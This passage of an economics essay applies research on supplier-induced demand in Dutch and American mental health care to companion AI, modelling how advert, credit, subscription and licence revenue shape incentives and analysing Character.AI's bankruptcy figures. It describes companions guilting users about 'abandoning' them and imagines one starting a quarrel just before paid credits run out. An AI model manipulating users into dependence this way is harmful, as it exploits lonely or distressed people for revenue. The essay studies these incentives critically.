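One way to eliminate bunching would be to pay a single fee per client, however long treatment lasts. An American organization that managed mental health care for insurers did this in the 1990s. In *Risk sharing and the supply of mental health services*, Rosenthal (2000) compared the therapists who switched with others who still earned a fee for every visit. Those who switched reduced outpatient visits by 20 to 25%. The size of the reduction depended on how much of their income came from such contracts, much as the chest surgeons who lost the most from Medicare's fee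 cut responded the most.

Douven and colleagues describe Rosenthal's therapists as salaried, but the therapists received a fixed sum per case. A therapist paid this way gains by finishing early and taking on another patient, whereas a salaried therapist earns the same either way.

Some of the care moved elsewhere. *Financial incentives may influence health care providers' mental health treatment decisions*, a US government summary, reports that Rosenthal's 1999 companion study found clients under the fixed payment more likely to receive medication or a referral to a self-help programme or community mental health centre. These options cost the therapist less, though not necessarily the client. The summary also reports that visits would fall by 10% instead of 25% if the fixed payment were $100 higher. A larger lump sum doesn't make another visit more profitable, so this looks like an income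 effect, with better-paid therapists feeling less need to economize. The organization may also have set higher payments for clients who needed more visits anyway.

Neither study shows whether clients were worse off with fewer visits. A quarter of the visits may have been unnecessary, or therapists may have stopped treating people halfway through. Hickson's trial of paediatric residents has the same limitation.

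An older study, Jennison and Ellis (1987), examined the opposite change, from salary to fee-for-service, in a single group practice. Visits per therapist per month rose by 18%, according to Douven and colleagues' account of the study. That figure counts visits per therapist, not per client, so it can't by itself support the common claim that fees cause over-treatment. The same rise could occur if therapists worked longer hours or filled empty slots with new clients, which a practice with a waiting list might welcome.

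The American results make it less likely that the Dutch findings are peculiar to the Netherlands. They come from a different health system and earlier decades, and in each case therapists provided more visits when they earned more by doing so. The exact Dutch percentages probably wouldn't apply in other countries, because they depend on where the thresholds were and on clients paying very little for an extra session.

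### Therapists who ignored the thresholds

Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier (2015) report in *Do Extrinsically Motivated Mental Health Care Providers Have Better Treatment Outcomes?* that some Dutch therapists ended all their treatments at a payment threshold, most did so occasionally, and some ignored the thresholds. These differences make it possible to estimate how heavily each therapist weighs profit against the client's benefit, which is normally hidden.

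Douven, Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier (2017), in *Do Altruistic Mental Health Care Providers Have Better Treatment Outcomes?*, distinguished altruistic therapists from financially motivated ones by their behaviour around the thresholds. The altruistic therapists gave shorter treatments and reported better outcomes, but the scheme paid them less per client.

This result is odd if the two groups differ only in how long they continue therapy. A few extra sessions should help the client a little or, at worst, do nothing. Unless the additional therapy was harmful, the altruistic therapists must have differed in some other way too. They may have been more skilled, put more effort into each session, or had clients who were easier to help.

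The way the therapists measured outcomes could also explain part of the gap. They scored their own clients at the start and end of treatment on the Global Assessment of Functioning, which rates how well a person feels and copes with daily life. A therapist who ends treatment because the client seems better will naturally record a good final score, while one who ends it because it has reached 800 minutes may not. Therapists who score generously might also happen to take little notice of fees. The study is good evidence that therapists differ greatly in how they respond to money, and weaker evidence that the ones who ignore it get people better faster.

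### When a fifth of the patients disappeared

If therapists lengthen treatments to earn more, they should do so most when they are short of money. The Dutch government unintentionally tested this in 2012 and 2013 when, to save money, it removed two groups of milder conditions (together about 17% of treatments) from the basic insurance package. It also made patients pay more towards their care and cut the maximum fees by 5.5%. The number of treatments fell by roughly 20%.

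*Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock in mental health* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet, 2021) examines how therapists treated the clients who remained. Its design resembles that of Gruber and Owings's study of obstetricians, but the Dutch records also included a score for each client before and after treatment.

The self-employed therapists lost about a fifth of their work and made almost no attempt to recover it from their remaining clients. Their treatments became 2.1% longer, after adjusting for changes in the kinds of clients they saw. Their average fee per treatment rose by 1.1%, which could have been due to chance. Even among therapists whose earlier bunching identified them as financially motivated, the average fee rose by only about 2.5%.

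Douven and colleagues think the stepped fee schedule discouraged therapists from adding more sessions. A financially motivated therapist was already ending treatments just past a threshold, so a few more sessions would not have raised the fee. To earn a higher fee for a client at 800 minutes, the therapist would have had to continue to 1,800 minutes, nearly 17 hours more.

A therapist with an emptier diary would still have gained financially from adding those 17 hours. At the earlier fees for depression, they would have brought in €1,653, or about €99 an hour, for time that might otherwise have earned nothing. So something besides profit must have stopped therapists from doing this. Douven and colleagues infer that even the financially motivated therapists cared somewhat about their clients. Clients might also have refused, or an insurer might have noticed. Under an ordinary fee per visit,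 a therapist can add a single session, which is a small burden on the client and easy to justify. Under the staircase, a therapist could earn more only by more than doubling the treatment.

The institutions had much less reason to respond, because their staff had long-term contracts and salaries that didn't depend on how long a treatment lasted. Yet they lengthened treatments by 7.9%, adding roughly an hour and forty minutes per client to an average of about 1,250 minutes. Face-to-face time rose in the same proportion as paperwork, so the increase wasn't just administrative. The clients' scores improved by the same amount as before.

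### Over-treatment without a profit motive

Most likely, the institutions suddenly had time to spare. Before 2012, adults waited about five weeks for a first appointment and another five for treatment to begin, and staff had probably been keeping treatments shorter than they would have liked. Then the number of patients fell by a fifth while the number of employees stayed about the same, and therapists used the free hours to give each client more treatment, which they believed in.

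Money could still have influenced institutions. Managers negotiated each year's budget partly on past activity, and might have worried that a fall in recorded minutes would lead to a cut. But Douven and colleagues point out that large budget cuts did not occur. They also found that the institutions that lost the most patients did not lengthen treatments the most, as they would be expected to if managers were trying to replace lost activity. In an earlier version of the study, *Treatment responses of mental health care providers after a demand shock*, Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet (2019) raised the possibility that staff got less done per hour. They could not fully separate these explanations, but the evidence fits sincere belief better than a profit motive.

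It is harder to tell whether the extra treatment was wasted. After the reform, the average client was more severely ill, because people with milder conditions had dropped out. If the remaining clients were also sicker in ways the records missed, they might have needed longer treatment to make the same progress. Douven and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, age, starting score and other characteristics, which reduced the estimated increase from 12.2% to 7.9%. More adjustments might reduce it further. But the same adjustments removed nearly all of the increase among self-employed therapists, which suggests that they capture most of what changed.

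Douven and colleagues also had no unaffected group to compare the institutions with, so they had to assume that the trend from 2008 to 2011 would otherwise have continued. This is a reasonable assumption because the trend had been fairly flat and the lengthening in 2012 was large by comparison.

The outcome score is the weakest part of the study. With 3.9 million treatments, chance is hardly a problem, and the results rule out an average gain of more than about a hundredth of a point on the ten-point scale. But the scale is so crude that someone could go from weekly panic attacks to monthly ones, or reconcile with a sister, without moving up a point. The therapists rated their own results, which is less worrying here than in the study of altruism. Therapists who had given a client extra sessions would, if anything, be inclined to see more improvement, and these therapists reported no extra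 improvement.

If the extra sessions were useless, the institutions were over-treating people but not inducing demand in McGuire's sense, because the therapists thought they were helping. The same is true of sincerely overconfident surgeons. Removing the profit from longer treatment does not prevent this kind of over-treatment. Before 2012, a shortage of time had kept it in check, and Douven and colleagues conclude in the 2019 version that "loose budgets may result in over-treatment".

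## Does the reasoning about clinicians carry over to companion AI?

Companion AI has most of the features that let doctors induce demand and lacks several of the constraints on them, but the theory needs two changes to fit. McGuire's definition depends on what the provider believes is best for the client, and a software company may have no belief about any particular user. The formula for the provider's choice also assumes that each treatment is a separate event, whereas an hour with a companion today may make someone want another tomorrow.

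### What companions have in common with clinics

Patients can't easily judge how much care is good for them, and neither can people who talk to a companion AI. Someone who chats with one every evening knows whether they enjoy it, but can't know whether they will be lonelier in a year, or how they would feel now if they had joined a choir instead. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that buyers can't tell even afterwards whether they needed as much as they got.

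*The physician-patient relationship as a game of strategic information transmission*, an article in *Health Economics*, uses game theory to work out when this ignorance matters. It concludes that the standard economic version of induced demand applies only to an expensive treatment that works equally well for several conditions but is worth its cost for just some of them. Long conversations may fit this description. Two hours of comfort might help both someone going through a divorce and someone who has had a dull day at work, but ten minutes would have been enough for the dull day.

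With companion AI, as with clinicians, the adviser can also be the seller. Johnson reports that doctors who own part of a scanning facility or surgery centre recommend treatment more often. In Japan, where doctors sell the drugs they prescribe, the profit on each drug affects what they prescribe. A companion combines the two roles even more closely because the product itself gives the advice. If a user asks it whether to go to bed, its maker may earn more if the user stays up.

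Benefit is also hard to measure in both fields. The Dutch government started programmes to develop quality indicators for mental health care, but Douven and colleagues cite a 2013 report that found most of the indicators unstable and poor.

Companion AI is easier to study than medicine in one respect, because researchers can largely ignore the take-it-or-leave-it offers that McGuire distinguishes from induced demand. A company can cap the number of messages, but it can't make anyone talk for forty minutes. If a new version lengthens conversations, either people find it better or it influences them in some other way, and researchers still have to tell these apart.

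### Restraints that companions lack

Doctors have professional and social obligations that keep them from being simply salespeople, a point Batifoulier and Da Silva (2014) trace to a 1963 article by Kenneth Arrow. In the formula, these obligations lower α, the weight a provider gives to its own profit. The maker of a companion needs no licence, and the staff who choose its targets never meet the user. Its α is probably higher than a doctor's, though that is a guess. Courts may provide some restraint instead. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles blamed Meta and Google for negligent design and awarded $6 million in damages, according to *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on social media by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026).

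Insurers can refuse to pay for needless operations, and nobody provides a similar check on companion AI. But insurance also encourages overuse, because a patient who pays almost nothing for an extra session has little reason to turn it down. Companion users pay for their own subscriptions, but on a free app they spend only time, and they may not notice how much until the next morning.

In the Netherlands, a shortage of staff time kept salaried therapists from over-treating people until the number of patients fell by a fifth. A chatbot can hold a huge number of conversations at once, so its closest equivalent to that limit is the cost of computing. Because the company pays for each message, it has a reason to keep conversations short unless they bring in more than they cost.

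Companion users can also quit whenever they like, which is a real protection. Patients have it too, and in some of the models Johnson describes, doctors who induce too much demand lose patients or damage their reputation. But a course of treatment normally ends, while Knox and colleagues list the lack of a natural endpoint among the potentially harmful traits of companions. They cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting it, and reports of companions responding with messages about being hurt or afraid. They present the link between this trait and lasting harm as a hypothesis. They also mention a gentler design from the 1990s, in which some Tamagotchi virtual pets grew up, found a partner and moved out.

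### Overuse that nobody intended

A company can cause overuse without wanting to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that cares only about its users' wellbeing but harms them because it assumes that people do what they want to do. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

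Each person in the model has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If a post or video hooks the impulsive side, the person goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Suppose a chatbot's replies worked the same way, and each had a 50% chance of hooking the user. Once the thoughtful side wanted to stop, the user would still read one more reply on average, or nine more if the chance were 90%. The company's records would show longer sessions, just as they would if the conversation had become more worthwhile.

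More engagement is sometimes a good sign. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a host should refill a bowl of salad, and that usage records alone can't show whether a product is more like salad or chips. In their model, a platform can also raise engagement steadily until its users suddenly quit, because users' thoughtful side still decides whether to visit at all.

In the formula, this well-meaning company has an α of zero, but its users still overuse the product because the company has misjudged B(x), their benefit. The salaried Dutch therapists who lengthened treatments may have made a similar mistake. But they had met their clients and formed an opinion about them, whereas an automated test only compares averages. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this kind of overuse is possible, but don't establish how common it is.

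### A definition that doesn't depend on beliefs

Taken literally, McGuire's definition would exclude any company where nobody has considered whether a user should talk for thirty minutes or sixty, because a company with no view of the user's interests can't act against that view. One could look for a view in the chatbot, which can readily give sensible advice about screen time, but that advice may not affect which features the company keeps.

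Judging care by what a fully informed patient would choose avoids this problem, and The Incidental Economist's *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care* also uses this standard. Labelle, Stoddart and Rice add in *A re-examination of the meaning and importance of supplier-induced demand* that researchers should consider whether the service works, as well as whether the provider is a faithful adviser. For software, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time.

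Together these ideas suggest a workable restatement. A companion AI induces demand when:

- its maker keeps a feature because the feature raises use or retention
- the feature leads people to use the companion more than they would choose in advance if they knew its effects
- the extra use brings them no matching benefit.

It doesn't matter whether a manager, an engineer or an automated test came up with the feature. A chatbot that asks a new question whenever the user says goodnight would probably count, but one that remembers the name of the user's sister probably wouldn't, even if it added as many minutes.

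People's advance choices aren't always right, either. Someone may plan to spend no time with a companion because they find it embarrassing, and then benefit from an unplanned conversation. Allcott and colleagues also note that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them. The restatement therefore includes benefit as a separate condition, though somebody then has to measure it.

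### How the source of revenue changes the incentive

The earlier formula had one profit figure per unit of care. A companion's maker can earn from minutes and from loyalty, and it pays for computing. If x is the number of minutes that a user spends per day, its profit is:

profit(x) = F + (r − c) · x + s · ρ(x)

F is a flat fee, r is revenue per minute from adverts or credits, and c is the cost per minute. ρ(x) is the chance that the user keeps subscribing, and s is how much that is worth to the company. The company does best, by its own lights, where

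B′(x) = −α · (r − c + s · ρ′(x))

The flat fee drops out because the company receives it however long the user talks. The last term, s · ρ′(x), is the subscription value of the extra loyalty that one more minute of talking creates.

Suppose that α is 1, so the company weighs its profit and the user's benefit equally, and that after x minutes, another minute benefits the user by 3 − 0.1x cents. The first few minutes are worth nearly 3 cents each. After thirty minutes, each further minute does more harm than good, perhaps by cutting into sleep. These invented numbers show how each source of revenue changes the length of use the company would design for.

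| Situation | r | c | s · ρ′(x) | Minutes per day | User's total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | – | – | – | 30 | 45¢ |
| Revenue from each minute | 1.5¢ | 0.5¢ | 0 | 40 | 40¢ |
| Flat fee, no effect on loyalty | 0 | 0.5¢ | 0 | 25 | 43.75¢ |
| Flat fee, minutes build loyalty | 0 | 0.5¢ | 1.0¢ | 35 | 43.75¢ |

A company that charges a flat fee and gains no loyalty from longer use would rather people talked less. Similarly, doctors who are paid a fixed amount per patient (capitation) spend less time with each one, according to several studies that Johnson lists. A companion company might save money by limiting messages or shortening replies.

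The retention term can reverse this and push the company's target past 30 minutes, but only if extra minutes keep people subscribed even as the benefit shrinks, for instance through habit or guilt about leaving. If people stayed only because the companion helped them, ρ would be highest at 30 minutes, when it helps them most, and the company would aim for somewhere between 25 and 30.

A company that sells subscriptions profits more from users' attachment than from the minutes they spend talking. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month and 90% of subscribers renew each month. The average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $100. If a more affectionate companion raises the renewal rate to 92%, the average subscriber stays for twelve and a half months and pays $125, even if nobody talks for any longer. A feature that added ten minutes a day without increasing loyalty would only cost the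 company about $1.50 a month in computing. Attachment may be healthy, so this isn't necessarily bad for users. But a fall in minutes wouldn't prove that a subscription company had stopped encouraging dependence.

A company that earns revenue from both adverts and subscriptions has to trade one off against the other. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, study this choice for AI systems that answer search queries. They find that the company should show an advert only when the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one, including the chance that the user will subscribe.

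Ichihashi and Kim (2022) are more optimistic about flat fees in *Addictive Platforms*. In their model, a platform can make its service more addictive, which lowers the value of joining but makes each further minute more attractive to those who have joined. Platforms that earn only from a price unrelated to attention don't make their service addictive. However, the consumer in this model decides only once whether to join, before using the service and with full knowledge of how addictive it is. Real subscribers decide every month whether to stay, and the retention term matters once they have grown attached.

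### When use today raises demand tomorrow

Having a knee operation doesn't usually make someone want another, but companionship may work differently. The economics paper *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) defines a person as potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now increases how much they consume later. By this definition, people can be addicted to cocaine, jogging, religion or other people.

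Each use adds to what Becker and Murphy call consumption capital, a stock that fades over time. An addiction is harmful if a larger stock makes the person worse off later, and beneficial if it makes them better off. A harmful addiction also makes the same amount less satisfying than it used to be. A rational person considers both the money they spend on something and the future harm of using it. They are potentially addicted if a larger stock increases their desire by more than it increases the money and harm combined.

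Strong addictions have a tipping point. Below a certain stock of past use, use falls to zero, and above it, use grows towards a high level and stays there. A temporary shock can therefore have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who took up drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped when they came home, but many did not. A breakup could similarly push a companion user past the tipping point, and the habit might continue long after they recover.

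Becker and Murphy claim that addicts are generally carrying out a consistent plan. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, but attribute this to events such as bereavement or divorce, and argue that these people would be even unhappier without the addictive good. A company could make the same argument about unhappy users of its companion. As evidence that addicts consider the future, Becker and Murphy cite the 34% fall in smoking per person in the United States in the eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers. This shows that many smokers took the future into account, but not that those who carried on were following a plan they endorsed.

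### What happened when researchers paid people to use their phones less

If addicts are far-sighted, they should cut back before a price rise, because a smaller habit will make the higher price easier to bear. They should also not want to impose limits on their future use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested both predictions in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day before the experiment.

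Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during a three-week period. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had evidently made it easier to keep using them less, as the theory of habit predicts.

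But the participants showed little of the foresight in Becker and Murphy's theory. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, yet they cut back beforehand by only 12% as much as fully far-sighted people would have. They seem to have understood the habit, because when Allcott and colleagues asked them to predict their later use, they correctly expected the effect to last.

In a separate random draw, some participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Its use was optional, but 78% still had limits strict enough to matter in the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, and people were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks. People who were happily following a plan would have had no reason to give up money for the tool.

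Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, or 31% less time, if they had no trouble controlling themselves. About half of this difference comes directly from temptation, and the rest comes from habit, because giving in today increases tomorrow's demand. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

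The reductions in use are more certain than the 31%, which depends on the model's assumptions. The model predicted that the effect of the limits would grow as habits faded, but it shrank slightly. The participants were also volunteers during a pandemic, and the researchers walked them through setting the limits. A larger limitation here is that the experiment didn't compare different app designs. People have trouble controlling many things that no company has optimized, such as eating home-made cake, so the experiment can't show how much of the 48 minutes comes from engagement optimization.

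It does show why habit matters to a company's incentives. By these estimates, using the apps for an extra minute a day over three weeks leads to another 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, and the later effects add up to almost one extra minute. If the same were true of companions, the company in the worked example that earns a net 1 cent per minute would gain nearly 2 cents from each minute today. It would aim for nearly 50 minutes instead of 40, assuming habit left the user's benefit unchanged. For a company that charges a flat fee, with no loyalty effect, habit would nearly double the cost of each minute, and the company would aim for about 20 minutes instead of 25. But companion habits may differ from social media habits, and only trials with chatbots can show whether people come to want them more.

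### The case against the comparison

A critic could object that a companion is nothing like surgery. Surgery is a means to health, so there is a right amount of it, and patients depend on an expert to tell them what that is, whereas people want company for its own sake. Users experience each conversation directly and can compare it with other ways to spend an evening. If they dislike it, they can delete the app or switch to a rival. On this view, spending an hour a day with a companion is no more suspicious than spending an hour a day reading novels.

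Evidence from medicine supports part of this objection. *Physician agency and patient survival* examines a change in Medicare fees that led doctors to give more chemotherapy. The extra treatment extended the median life expectancy of lung cancer patients by about 18%. Doctors had been giving too little of an effective treatment, and a financial incentive corrected this. A companion company that has been limiting conversations to save on computing could likewise help people by letting them talk for longer. So the fact that a company profits from longer use doesn't by itself show that its product harms people. But the researchers could tell that the extra chemotherapy was worthwhile only because they had data on survival, and a company that records only minutes of use has no comparable measure of whether its users benefit.

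The freedom to leave protects users less than it seems to, because a product can waste a good deal of their time and still be worth keeping. In the worked example, the user who talks for 40 minutes still gets 40 cents of benefit out of a possible 45, so quitting would make them much worse off. Estimates for social media show a similar pattern. Allcott and colleagues put the annual loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion for all American users, while estimates of the value that people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

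Competition doesn't reliably help either. Ichihashi and Kim find that it makes platforms more addictive when people have little attention to spare, because rivals try to take time from each other, and less addictive when people have plenty. Lonely people with empty evenings may be closer to the second case, which is a point in the critic's favour.

The argument that users know best holds for many of them. In the phone experiment, 42% of participants thought they used their phones the right amount, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. But many participants were willing to pay for help putting their phones down, even though they could have done it themselves at any time. Direct experience evidently doesn't stop people from using something more than they want to.

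The critic's strongest objection concerns purpose. A therapist tries to help the client stop needing therapy, but nobody expects a friend or a novelist to aim for that. Someone may enjoy role-play with a fictional character for years without anything being wrong. The comparison with clinicians fits best when a company offers relief from loneliness or distress, because the user then has a problem that should get better, as a patient does.

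## How do companion AI companies earn money, and when does more use pay?

Companion AI companies earn money from adverts, subscriptions, message credits and other small purchases, and licences sold to employers or health systems. Many combine two or three of these. For the question of dependence, a company's total revenue matters less than what it gains when an existing user uses the product a little more.

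| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | Nearest way of paying clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts | More minutes in which to show them | Fee-for-service |
| Message credits and in-app purchases | More messages, and moments when people will pay to go on | Fee-for-service |
| Flat subscription | More months before the user cancels | Capitation |
| Licence priced per employee or patient | Renewal of the contract | Capitation |
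| Licence priced per active user | More people who open the app at all | A fixed fee per case |
| Licence priced per session | More sessions | Fee-for-service |

### Adverts

When an app shows adverts, the advertiser rather than the user pays for each extra minute, much as an insurer pays for each extra visit to a doctor. Unlike an insurer, an advertiser has no reason to question needless use, because it is buying attention, and the attention of a user who should be asleep is just as useful to it.

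General assistants have only recently begun to carry adverts. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, a plan costing $8 a month. Its more expensive plans would stay free of adverts (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026). By the end of August, adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, as OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this was less than $1 a year for each of them. In October, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that its advertising business had reached 89 countries and had attracted over 100,000 advertisers so far.

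OpenAI's advertising principles include the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The software developer Reece (2026) doubts that a company earning money from adverts can resist wanting more of them, and a column on Advisor Perspectives (2026) calls this promise harder to keep than OpenAI's others. Both pieces were written in January, before the adverts started, so they were predictions and had no evidence that OpenAI had broken the promise.

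In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent as its measure of success but says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It argues that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. Often they do, but someone who returns every evening out of habit is counted the same way. OpenAI could keep its promise not to optimize for time spent and still optimize for retention.

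Advertising may give a general assistant less reason to encourage emotional conversations than it gives a dedicated companion app. OpenAI describes people who are choosing software or planning a renovation. A kitchen company would pay to reach people planning a renovation, but it has little reason to advertise to someone talking about a breakup. Almost all conversations in a dedicated companion app are emotional, so it would have to sell adverts alongside those.

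### Credits and small purchases

Users who buy messages in batches feel the cost of carrying on, which gives them some protection that insured patients lack.

However, the company also decides when to ask for the money. Suppose an app sells 100 messages for $2, and a user's credits run out just before a companion makes up with them after a quarrel. The user will probably pay more readily than they would after a dull chat about the weather, so the company would profit if the companion started a quarrel around message 95. The Dutch fee staircase similarly rewarded therapists for reaching a threshold. Selling credits creates an incentive to time quarrels this way, but a company could sell them without ever acting on it.

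Character.AI added in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Subscriptions and adverts add up to all of the company's August revenue, so the purchases seem to have earned very little, unless the company counted them under one of those headings.

### Subscriptions

A Character.AI subscription costs $9.99 a month and adds extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that Replika is much smaller than Character.AI but depends more on subscriptions and earns more per user.

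When a company charges a flat fee, its income depends more on how long customers stay subscribed than on how much they talk. Its ideal customer pays every month and seldom talks, but few people would keep paying for a companion they never talk to, so the company needs customers to talk enough to stay attached.

### Licences

An employer might buy a support chatbot for its staff, or a health system might offer one to people waiting for therapy. Whether the maker gains from more use depends on how the buyer pays. If an employer pays $2 a month for each of 1,000 staff, the maker earns $2,000 a month whether or not anyone opens the app, and every conversation adds to its costs. If the employer instead pays $10 for each person who uses the app at least once that month, the maker has a strong reason to get people to try it but none to keep them talking, because further sessions that month earn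 nothing more.

A fee per session would again give the company a reason to provide more sessions. Even with a fixed price, the company may still benefit from more use, because a manager deciding whether to renew the contract may look at how many staff use the app and how often.

### What Character.AI earned and spent

The bankruptcy of Character.AI made the finances of a large companion company public. Rijo reports the main figures from a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, in October 2026. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. In August the company took in $5.3 million, about $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from adverts, which it had launched in mid-2025. It was losing $8–9 million a month.

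Bot Mutiny, citing figures that the news site 404 Media took from the same declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026 and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits. Dividing all the figures by 12 million users gives a rough monthly account per user.

| Item | Company total per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions (August) | $2.8 million | 23¢ |
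| Adverts (August) | $2.5 million | 21¢ |
| Computing (average, January–August) | $7.0 million | 58¢ |
| Salaries and benefits (average, January–August) | $2.5 million | 21¢ |

The average user therefore brought in 44 cents a month and cost 58 cents in computing alone. The company, which had faced lawsuits over harm to young users, blamed part of its trouble on legal costs. But according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, its filings show that the business would have been unsustainable even without those costs. The table supports this, since computing and salaries together exceed revenue by about $4 million a month.

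If more conversation were simply more money, a company whose users averaged two hours a day should have been rich.

### What the averages hide

An average across all users is misleading because a small group of subscribers supplied more than half of Character.AI's revenue. If each paid the full $9.99 a month, there were about 280,000 subscribers, or roughly 1 in 43 users. Discounts would make the real number higher. Suppose subscribers and free users talked equally long and each cost 58 cents a month in computing. The company would then keep $9.41 from each subscriber and lose 37 cents on each free user, who brought in about 21 cents from adverts. One subscriber could cover the losses on about 25 free users, but Character.AI had about 42 free users for every subscriber.

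These sums also show why a company might accept users who talk for hours and pay nothing. A free user who eventually subscribes for one month makes up for about two years of losses on them. Long free conversations serve partly as a sample, and they make money if enough people grow attached and subscribe.

Conversation also costs very little to produce. If all 12 million users talked for two hours every day, computing cost about 1 cent per hour of conversation. If only a quarter of them opened the app on a given day and talked for two hours, it cost about 4 cents. Even at 4 cents, a subscriber would have to talk for more than eight hours a day to use up a $9.99 monthly subscription, although voice calls probably cost more than text. Both estimates are far below the half a cent per minute (30 cents per hour) in the previous section's worked example. A subscription company therefore has less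 reason to keep conversations short to save on computing than that example implied, and keeping subscribers loyal matters more.

So heavy use lost money on free users and barely reduced the profit from subscribers. Adams didn't break down how long each group talked, and the averages don't show how use was spread among users. Ten people average two hours a day if they all talk for two hours, but also if eight talk for half an hour and two talk for eight hours. Any worry about dependence would be very different in the two cases.

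The average can also mislead about trends. It would rise if casual users left and nobody else changed their habits, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean the app became much more compelling. Multiplying monthly users by average minutes a day gives 1.5 billion minutes for the older figures (20 million users and 75 minutes) and 1.44 billion for the newer ones. Starting in October 2025, the company restricted and then ended open-ended chats for users under 18. Rijo points out that Adams didn't specify whether the newer figures come from before or after that change.

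### Where the margin is heading

Adverts covered only about 36% of the computing bill, so whatever the true number of hours, an average hour of conversation cost Character.AI nearly three times what it earned from advertisers. On those figures, the company had a financial reason to keep free conversations short, unless they led to subscriptions.

That reason weakened as the company's computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026. Some of the saving may reflect a smaller audience, but much of it came from adapting freely available models instead of developing its own from scratch, and from moving to cheaper chips. Sacra adds that a change in January 2026 halved the cost of each token, the small chunk of text that language models read and write.

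Revenue moved the other way. In January 2024, subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million, or 4 cents for every dollar the company spent on computing in an average month that year. By August 2026, revenue from all sources was 76 cents for every dollar spent on computing. At August's rate, adverts would bring in about $2.50 a year per monthly user, at least two and a half times what ChatGPT was earning per weekly user.

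Free conversations would have paid for themselves if advertising revenue per hour had risen by a further factor of 2.8, if computing costs had fallen by nearly two thirds, or if smaller changes in both had together closed the gap. Advertising revenue had already risen fivefold. Growth that fast seldom lasts, because it starts from almost nothing, but the break-even point doesn't look far away. A company that passes it goes from wanting shorter free conversations to wanting longer ones, even though its users' needs haven't changed.

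An extra hour of use may also cost the company less than an average hour. A company that rents enough chips for its evening peak may also be paying for them at four in the morning, when many are idle. Part of the computing bill is for adapting models, and that part stays the same however long people talk. For both reasons, some late-night conversations may already have been profitable.

Other companies may have become profitable earlier. Sacra estimated that Chai had reached about $40 million in yearly revenue, partly by using smaller models that cost less to run. In July 2026, Chai AI (2026) announced annual recurring revenue of $100 million. This figure is the current month's subscription income multiplied by twelve, so it implies about $8.3 million a month, well above Character.AI's $5.3 million. Revenue isn't profit, but Chai's growth makes it harder to treat Character.AI's failure as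 proof that companion AI can't be profitable.

The economics are different for large platforms. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Meta can give away AI characters inside Instagram and WhatsApp because they increase use of its other products. An hour with a chatbot could lose money by itself and still be worthwhile for Meta if it brings people back to an app with adverts. This is Sacra's interpretation of the business, not a finding about what Meta's managers aim for.

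### Growth at a loss

A company can also want more use while losing money on it, because its owners hope to sell their shares for more than they paid. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but at the start of 2024 its subscriptions were bringing in only about $7 million a year. Investors must have been paying for what the company might become. A large audience that talked to its chatbots for more than an hour a day was probably a good part of the attraction, along with the technology.

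At later valuations, revenue growth would have been worth almost as much to a company's owners. When Character.AI was considering a sale or new funding in 2025, PYMNTS calculated that a $1 billion price would be 33 times its yearly revenue, roughly in line with other AI apps. Suppose a new feature keeps free users talking for longer, adding $1 million a year in advertising revenue and $3 million in computing costs. The feature would lose the company $2 million a year, but at 33 times revenue it would make the owners $33 million richer on paper. Sensible investors would also consider the costs, but in a fast-growing market they may expect those to fall. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

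This motive is plausible, but the public figures don't show what investors demanded of Character.AI or which targets its managers set in response. The motive also lasts only while somebody is willing to cover the losses.

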